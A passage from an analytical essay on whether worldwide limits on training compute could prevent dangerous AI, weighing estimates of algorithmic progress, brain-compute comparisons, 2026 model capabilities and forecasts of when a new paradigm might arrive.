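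A later paper by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used scores on tests of ability instead of loss and estimated a rate of about 6-fold a year. Scher (2025) describes its method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats a model's capability as *k* · log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute and *b* represents the quality of its methods. It first estimates *k* from families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size, then calculates *b* for the other models and tracks how *b* rises over time.

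The result depends heavily on *k*. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that each year's models score 8 points higher than the last year's at the same compute. Better methods then have the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.8, or about 6, each year. If ten times as much compute adds only 5 points, the same 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^1.6, or about 40. Ho and others estimated *k* from only 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama, and their interval for the result runs from 2-fold to 50-fold.

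Scher used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, he listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. He then fitted a line to their compute over time. At a score of 30, for example, the trend across five such models between December 2024 and September 2025 suggests that the training compute needed fell 17-fold per year. The median across the scores was 16-fold and the weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

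The higher figure relies heavily on a single score, 45 points, where six models released within seven months imply a fall of 30,000-fold a year. That can hardly be a lasting trend. Without that score, the same weighted average is about 25-fold. Scher also acknowledges that developers may have trained recent models for the benchmarks, and that he used the models' scores at the highest reasoning setting, where extra computation at run time makes up for some training compute. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

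Even so, a direct comparison supports a high rate for some models. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen model about seven and a half months apart, and the newer one performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall about 40-fold.

Scher's figure is so much higher than the one from Ho and colleagues partly because he measures how fast others catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, and he includes improvements from the later stages of training. Those who catch up can use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a Google model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself. A builder can distill a dangerous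 system only if someone has already trained one, so the catch-up rate overstates how quickly a worldwide limit would fail if governments imposed it before that happened.

Better data also explains some of the difference. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the measured gains come from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining older and newer model designs with older and newer collections of web text. They found that data accounted for most of the improvement between 2019 and 2025, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. The compute needed for a given capability could therefore keep falling without better algorithms, as long as developers kept finding better text.

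After reviewing these estimates, Epoch AI settles on about 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It adds that this number is a rough judgment that could easily change. At the low end, Byrnes thinks that refinements to the learning algorithm since the transformer add up to less than 10-fold since 2018, or around 30% a year. His figure leaves out gains from better data, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

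### How long a limit would last

Suppose a dangerous system would require 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and governments prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit no longer prevents someone from training such a system once better methods have cut the requirement 1,000-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes ln 1,000 / ln *r* years.

Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once someone could train a dangerous system on a single consumer graphics card. A good gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. The last column shows how long the requirement would take to fall to that amount.

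| Annual fall in required compute | Source of the rate | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, learning algorithm only | 26 | 48 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho and others' 2025 paper | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.7 | 3.1 |

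The starting figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is an assumption, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. If the true figure is ten times higher, the limit lasts another 2.1 years at the 3-fold rate but seven more months at the 60-fold rate. Governments could set a lower limit, but that would prohibit a larger number of ordinary models. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out even DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an unusually efficient model from 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

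The table assumes that the computing requirement falls at a constant rate. If new methods save less at smaller scales, the fall should slow as the requirement shrinks. For example, a new design that saves a factor of ten when training takes 10²⁷ FLOP might save only a factor of three or four when it takes 10²⁵ FLOP.

For example, suppose that the requirement falls 6-fold a year while it is above 10²⁵ FLOP and 3-fold a year after that. It then reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after 4.7 years, modestly later than the 3.9 years it would take if the 6-fold rate continued. A small group that has only 10²¹ FLOP would wait 11 years instead of 7.7. The rates are invented, but the pattern follows from the assumption. Scale-dependent gains protect best against builders with the least compute, and less well against a company or government that can train right up to the limit.

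A second reason to expect a slower fall under a limit is that part of the historical rate came from developers using the transformer at ever larger scales, as in Byrnes's thought experiment. Builders under a fixed limit can't do that. Gundlach and colleagues show the effect with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The algorithmic gain of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Today's builders already have the transformer, so the második comparison is closer to what they can expect, unless someone finds another design whose advantage grows in the same way.

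A builder might also try to get around the limit without reducing the total compute. One method is distributed training, which spreads a run over many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Another is to train a smaller model and let it reason for longer when it runs. Both would make a limit harder to enforce, but neither shows that dangerous AI can be built without large amounts of compute. Barnett points out that if longer reasoning becomes dangerous only on large clusters, those clusters may already be under supervision.

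### Would a limit also slow the discovery of better methods?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough limit might slow the fall itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much they have needed so far. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it.

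The table shows five of the 36 and gives hardware amounts in H100s. The H100 is a standard NVIDIA data-center chip that Barnett rates at about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention (calculates attention with less memory traffic) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (divides the memory that training needs among many chips) | negligible | 50 |
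| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to divide compute between a larger network and more text) | 1.05 × 10²³ | unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown |

Barnett then considered two extremely strict caps, one limiting researchers to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and the other to eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

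The two caps exclude partly different innovations, so together they would have excluded more than either one alone. A quarter of the list took almost no computation to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check whether the results were as good without training a full model. But testing methods such as ZeRO takes many chips, even if only for a short time. Losing some of these methods would hardly have mattered, since a group with eight chips has little use for a way to coordinate thousands.

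The study omits a good deal of research, so it understates how much compute research took. Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, so he misses failed attempts, which could have taken much more compute than the successful ones. He had no access to the methods of closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scales. Most of the papers also lack the large follow-up tests that show whether an innovation still works in a leading model.

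But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economize. If their computing power were capped, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for ideas that take little computing power to test. The published totals are therefore weak evidence of the minimum that an innovation requires.

The caps might have more effect in the future. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level may slow progress. But researchers tend to use whatever hardware they have, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was necessary.

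These results partly conflict with the warning from Gundlach and colleagues that limits on compute would make important discoveries harder. According to their analysis, two changes produced most of the gains that depend on scale. One was the Chinchilla rule, which took a great deal of compute to discover because researchers had to train many large models to see the mistake in the earlier rule. The other was the transformer, which was far more valuable, yet its experiments used less than a thousandth as much compute as those behind the Chinchilla rule. It beat its rivals in small tests years before anyone could measure its full advantage. A cap on compute could therefore fail to prevent the next discovery of that kind, although it would make it harder for researchers to learn how good the new method was.

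### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is the most direct reason to doubt that every route needs a large data center. It runs on about 20 watts and can learn to speak, program and do original research within a few decades.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods starts from the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software.

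At that rate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, with a range from 10²² to 10²⁶. The middle estimate equals the limit in the example above and is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V3.2-Exp. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 11 days. One system with the abilities of a single person would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the same chips could then run about a thousand copies of it, all doing AI research.

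Byrnes thinks the requirement is even lower. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a single gaming card could run a system with human abilities at human speed, and also train it from scratch. He expects such a system to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. A gaming card does about a tenth as many operations per second as Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, so the guess about running the system falls within the published range. The guess about training is bolder, because a year on that card gives 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than even the low estimate for thirty years of human life. The system would have to learn with much less computation than a person uses, or train for several years.

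The guess rests largely on Byrnes's own views about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it in that essay. No working system of this type exists. If he is right, though, the rates in the earlier table don't apply, because they describe gradual improvements to language models. A limit on computing power might seem to work for years and then fail as soon as someone found the new method.

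One objection is that a newborn brain doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, and a lifetime of learning is comparable to the last stage of training a language model, which takes relatively little computing power. Byrnes replies that the genome is too small for this. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold less than a gigabyte of information for the entire body. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights. The genome can hold a good learning method and some useful starting points, but far less knowledge than pre-training puts into a model. Byrnes also argues that human brains use essentially one design, which changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and that people later invented farming, computers and rockets without further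 changes to it.

This is a good answer to the claim that evolution supplied the brain's knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim that evolution did a search that took a lot of computation, because a short description can be very hard to find. A safe's combination may have only a few digits, but a thief who has to guess it still needs many attempts. In a 2020 report on how much compute human-level AI might take, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a hundred trillion times the 10²⁷ in the example above.

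AI researchers would surely not have to repeat all of evolution's search. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and it could not plan ahead or learn from the reasons for a failure. Researchers can aim directly at intelligence, reason about why an idea failed, and study brains that already work. But we can't tell from these advantages how much of the search remains. Evolution took 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one lifetime, and we can't tell from the brain's existence alone where in that range a new discovery would fall, or whether it would take even less computation than a lifetime.

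The other difficulty is that people may not be able to discover a technique even if it is possible. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the layers of the cortex work. As Byrnes himself says, none has led to a simulation with any modern practical use, despite decades of work and billions of dollars. He takes this as evidence that an important idea is still missing, but it is equally good evidence that the idea is hard to find.

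The fact that no one has found a much better method doesn't prove that one is impossible. Critics object that someone would have found it by now, but Byrnes points to simple inventions that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that has remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof might turn out to be short. We can't tell from these examples when a better method will be found, and Byrnes's own estimate for human-level AI, "probably 5–25 years", is appropriately wide.

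Compute affects the search for such a method as well as its final use. If training a brain-like system once takes 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand full-scale attempts take 10²⁷, and a cap on compute would greatly slow anyone who could not learn enough from smaller tests. If Byrnes is right that one attempt takes about a year on a gaming card, a thousand attempts would need only a thousand cards, and tens of thousands of groups could afford at least one attempt. That would make discovering the method more likely, provided that researchers know roughly what to try.

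Large compute is a bottleneck by the definitions used earlier, because no currently known route to a dangerous system avoids it. The brain's efficiency at learning is a strong reason not to call it necessary. A limit on compute could plausibly delay builders who keep improving language models by several years, but it may not delay someone who discovers how to make a system learn as efficiently as a person does.

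## Can language models become dangerous without a further discovery?

Nobody has found a way to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person, and finding one could take decades. That delay offers some safety only if language models can't become dangerous sooner with existing methods.

The answer may depend on the kind of danger. A system could do serious harm in a single domain, such as computer security, while being mediocre at much else. Automating AI research takes a wider range of skills, because the system has to choose questions, run experiments and judge the results. Superintelligence would take even more ability, but Barnett's criteria for dangerous AI don't require it. Someone who is sure that language models will never become superintelligent may therefore still have good reason to worry about them.

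### Serious harm in one domain

Language models have probably already become dangerous in computer security. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 edition of that framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

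Astra's test scores fit this classification. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that it scored 100% on a security test called ExploitBench and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%. OpenAI reported these figures itself, so results on real software are more convincing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and is available only to approved security customers. Google was similarly careful with Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, giving cyber defenders access first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

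Astra's abilities don't prove that it could cause a catastrophe, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and OpenAI itself decides where its Critical level begins. But as far as outsiders can tell, those abilities did not require a new paradigm. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend).

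### Automated AI research

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although its own models made the ratings. Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

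These findings are compatible. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now takes none, research goes only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, because the other 74% takes as long as before. If Claude instead does its share three times as fast as people did, research goes 1/(0.74 + 0.26/3), or about 1.2, times as fast. For the pace to double, AI would have to eliminate half the time research takes. These estimates are rough because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, and cheap AI labor might also let a company try ideas it would otherwise have skipped.

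The most striking recent evidence about language models' research ability comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He says he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

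We have only Alpöge's word for how much of this Claude did, so that is less certain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in them. So a person seems to have supplied a central idea, which a language model then took further than he could have.

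Anthropic was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in August but, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), did not expect its methods to lead to a proof. If a developer can misjudge its own model by that much three months ahead, outsiders' confident claims about what language models will never do deserve some suspicion.

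AI research has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A model working on a proof can try a huge number of steps and keep the valid ones, because checking each step takes little compute. Testing a new training method requires experiments, and small ones can give misleading results. Language models can do useful parts of AI research, but nobody has publicly shown that they can carry out the whole process.

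### Superintelligence

No test measures superintelligence directly. The closest thing to a relevant trend comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of them. A system's score also depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

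The best score at the release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models scored lower that spring, at 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, Astra had reached 62.7%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Astra was tested with the Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects.

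Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already shown with an earlier model that these two features can make a great difference, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the low scores in spring may have understated what the models could do. The Standard scores also depend on settings, since Astra got 35.2% with no extra reasoning and only 17.5% with a little. But neither problem plausibly explains a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

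In the more generous harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected language models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. The result weakens the common objection that language models can't learn anything new without vast experience, although Astra had already had an enormous amount of training before its first game.

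ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real problems lack. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Superintelligence would go further than AGI, and a test that people can complete perfectly can show that a model has caught up with them but not how far it could surpass them.

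### Why people disagree about language models

Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence. He said it could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours, and that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

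People who expect present methods to be enough argue mainly from past progress. Abilities that critics said were missing have often appeared a year or two later, and models keep improving as developers add compute and better data. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of general ability with a score of 59, and PYMNTS reports that Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV conference in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

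The weakness of this argument is that the record covers only abilities that someone can score. A model that trains on a random sample of its own writing learns nothing on average, because it already predicts that writing as well as possible. It improves only when something picks out the better answers, as a computer can in mathematics and programming. No such checker exists for a ten-year business plan or a new scientific theory, and a model that trains on its own judgment there may become more confident in its mistakes. Whether language models can become dangerous without a further discovery may well depend on how much developers can improve them with imperfect checks.

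Others expect present methods to provide most of what is needed, but think one or two further discoveries will also be necessary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took roughly this view in 2025. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, is often suggested as the missing piece. Developers might manage without it by collecting what millions of copies of a model have learned and using that to train the next version. They would face the same difficulty as before, because somebody or something has to separate the lessons from the mistakes.

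LeCun called language models a dead end at a conference in July, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. One of his arguments compares the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a child sees. According to CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”*, a Vietnamese news article, a language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that a small child has already taken in as much data as the largest models, and that text alone will never be enough.

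His sums are right, but they support a weaker conclusion than he suggests. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes add little information. Children born blind receive almost none of this data and still learn to speak and reason. Developers can also train transformers on video as well as text. The comparison is therefore an argument against learning from text alone, and gives little evidence about the network design or the learning rule.

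LeCun's examples from driving and robotics are stronger, though the gap between machines and people may be closing. According to NDTV, one user replied to LeCun that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving taxis already carry passengers. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts is still a narrow task compared with what an eight-year-old can do.

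At an event in Seoul in October, LeCun also conceded that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, a Chinese news report. Those are among the main skills that hacking and AI research require, so a model can still attack a power company's computers even if it can't load a dishwasher. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) puts it in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, but the limits he sees in language models can't justify that much confidence by themselves.

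Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else, such as programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models can already do some of this combining themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote a program to find routes in a maze game, added rules for combat, modeled the guards' patrols, and built a program to check its predictions against what happened. Even if Marcus is right that neural networks need symbolic tools, a language model that can write those tools as needed would not require a new paradigm.

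Byrnes's objection in *Foom & Doom 1* is about independence. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help from a more intelligent being. He doesn't think language models will ever do the same without people, even with more training and better tools. He doesn't argue for this belief there, so readers can only wait to see whether he is right. The 2026 results don't settle the question, because even the longest proof is a single task with a definite end.

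### What researchers said in surveys

The best-known survey on this question is part of the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That is a large majority, but three things limit what we can conclude from it. The respondents answered more than a year before Astra and the Riemann proof. The phrase "current approaches" is vague, because training models to reason step by step was only a few months old, and some respondents may have counted it as current while others did not. The question was also only about AGI, so a respondent could consistently answer "unlikely" and still expect language models to become dangerous hackers or useful AI researchers.

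Other surveys are about when advanced AI will arrive rather than how. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. Both surveys were done before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

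### How long might a missing discovery take?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that superintelligence may not be as far away as many people assume, even if skeptics are right that it needs a new paradigm. The transformer is nine years old, so a rule of thumb called Lindy's law suggests a wait of about nine more years for something equally revolutionary. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so an advance on that scale should take about 16 more. He also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be only three years for the first kind of advance, or five for the second, which is about as long as many people expect language models to need to reach superintelligence anyway.

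He gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his numbers. Suppose that *a* years have passed since the last such discovery and that the whole gap until the next one is *T* years. If there is nothing special about the present, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. We will wait more than *t* further years if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, or in other words if *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of this is

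P(wait > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

If *a* is the time already passed, the chance of waiting more than a further *t* is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This chance is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait equals the time already passed. It is 3/4 when *t* = *a*/3, so there is a one-in-four chance that the wait will be no longer than a third of the time already passed. That is three years if nine have passed, and a little over five if 16 have passed.

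The result depends almost entirely on which discovery we start from. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to current language models, and the table shows the result of the same formula for each as of 2026.

| Landmark | Years since | Years until a 25% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 71% |
| Training on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 56% |
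| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 24% |
| Multilayer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 | 59 | 8% |
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 23 | 70 | 7% |

So the chance of a sufficient discovery within five years could be anywhere from 7% to 71%. LeCun expects the answer to lie within deep learning, so he probably belongs in the transformer row. Byrnes thinks a very different learning algorithm is needed, which might put him in the deep learning row or well below it.

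The list is also open to dispute because it leaves out backpropagation, which became popular in 1986 and which every strong model with a public design still uses. If the missing idea is as big as backpropagation, the 25% point is 13 years away.

The rule would also have done badly at some points in the past. In 1970, three years after the multilayer network, it would have given an even chance of the next landmark by 1973. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010, and the rule would have given only a 7% chance of a wait that long. In 2009, it would have given a 25% chance of a landmark within 14 years, but modern deep learning arrived the next year. We shouldn't expect a rule that uses a single number to do much better.

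Alexander also assumes that one discovery will be enough. The formula above also follows from assuming that discoveries arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and the same assumption also covers cases that need more than one discovery. The chance of at least two discoveries within *t* years is (*t*/(*a* + *t*))², which reaches 25% at *t* = *a*. If superintelligence needs two discoveries as big as the transformer, the 25% point moves from three years to nine. If it needs only one, but each new discovery has an even chance of being the right one, the 25% point is six years away.

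He thinks a new discovery could be put to use in less than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because most of that time went into scaling up and the large data centers now exist. This is plausible if the method runs well on current chips, but less so otherwise. He also expects that if language models stop improving, the leading companies will try the alternatives they already know about and within months find one that works. That assumes the right method is among them, and the many theories of how the brain learns have yet to produce a practical system.

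Alexander is right that even if superintelligence requires a new paradigm, that is no reason to feel safe until the 2040s. But by his figures, there is a 64% chance that a discovery on the scale of the transformer will take more than five years. Someone who thinks language models are missing something that big should expect superintelligence later than someone who doesn't, though neither can rule out an early date.

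### Could language models find the missing technique themselves?

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law suggests, partly because AI systems will help with the search. If they doubled the pace of research from now on, a three-year wait would become 18 months. Anthropic has not yet found a sustained doubling of this kind.

Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the next paradigm. He expects them to help only as search engines and programming libraries have. His example of a problem that can stay unsolved for a long time is the Riemann Hypothesis, and in 2025 he said that even billions of dollars from companies might not have been enough to solve it. That example now counts somewhat against him, because an AI company did work on the problem and, by Alpöge's account, Claude contributed far more than a search engine could.

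It does not refute Byrnes, though. Alpöge contributed an idea and had an exact statement to prove, while someone looking for a new paradigm has no such statement to aim at. We also don't know yet whether the Riemann Hypothesis has a short proof that everyone had missed, as Byrnes thought possible. Alpöge says a machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages, but mathematicians may find a much simpler version once they understand it.

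Byrnes adds that he doesn't much mind who makes the discovery, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterward. But who makes it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to prevent dangerous AI by blocking a technique. If a language model can find the missing technique, training that model is the first step on a route to superintelligence, even if language models could never become superintelligent themselves. Under Barnett's definition, such a model would already count as catastrophically dangerous.

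## What other routes are being tried, and what do they share?

Several well-funded groups are trying to build something different themselves instead of waiting for language models to find the missing technique. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the number of possible paths should make us more confident that somebody will eventually reach superintelligence, because if one path is blocked, researchers can take another.

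Bostrom described five routes to superintelligence: AI, copying a human brain into a computer, improving human brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and organizing people into more capable networks. He thought brain implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence and that better organizations might produce only a weak form of it. He expected biological improvement to work, but slowly. In an article for The Conversation, he added that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake us sooner.

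As with the invented routes earlier, the extra paths help less if they share an unsolved problem. If each of the five has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% when they are independent, but only 30% when they all succeed or fail together. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on these chapters, objected that there aren't really many paths and that they aren't independent.

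Bostrom saw some of the connections between these routes. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the same group's notes on a later chapter, he thought people who tried to copy a brain might end up with a cruder AI that borrows some of the brain's methods. He also thought more computing power could make up for less understanding, so cheaper hardware would help several routes at once.

Two paths might face completely different scientific problems and still depend on chips from the same factory. Bostrom's argument is then a strong reason to expect that scientific problems won't block every path, but a much weaker reason to expect that a government couldn't. A comparison of the machine routes therefore needs to cover what each one uses as well as how likely it is to work.

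### Learned world models

LeCun wants his world models to predict what will happen if a machine takes a certain action. Some world models predict the next video frame pixel by pixel, which LeCun considers wasteful. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to predict where a bouncing ball will go but not the ball's exact texture. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, instead predicts a short summary of the future.

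Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and two colleagues built a small system of this kind in *LeWorldModel* (2026). One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, *zₜ*. A second, the predictor, takes that list and an action, *aₜ*, and predicts the list for the next frame, *ẑₜ₊₁*. Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the encoder's actual list for that frame, *zₜ₊₁*.

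The system can minimize that loss without learning anything if the encoder turns every frame into the same list, because the predictor is then always right. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier systems avoided it with complicated losses or an already trained encoder. Maes and colleagues added one term to the loss that pushes the lists for different frames to spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

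To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then tries many random sequences of actions inside the predictor, keeps those that end closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to them, and repeats. Small errors build up with every predicted step, so it carries out only the first few actions before looking at the real scene and planning again.

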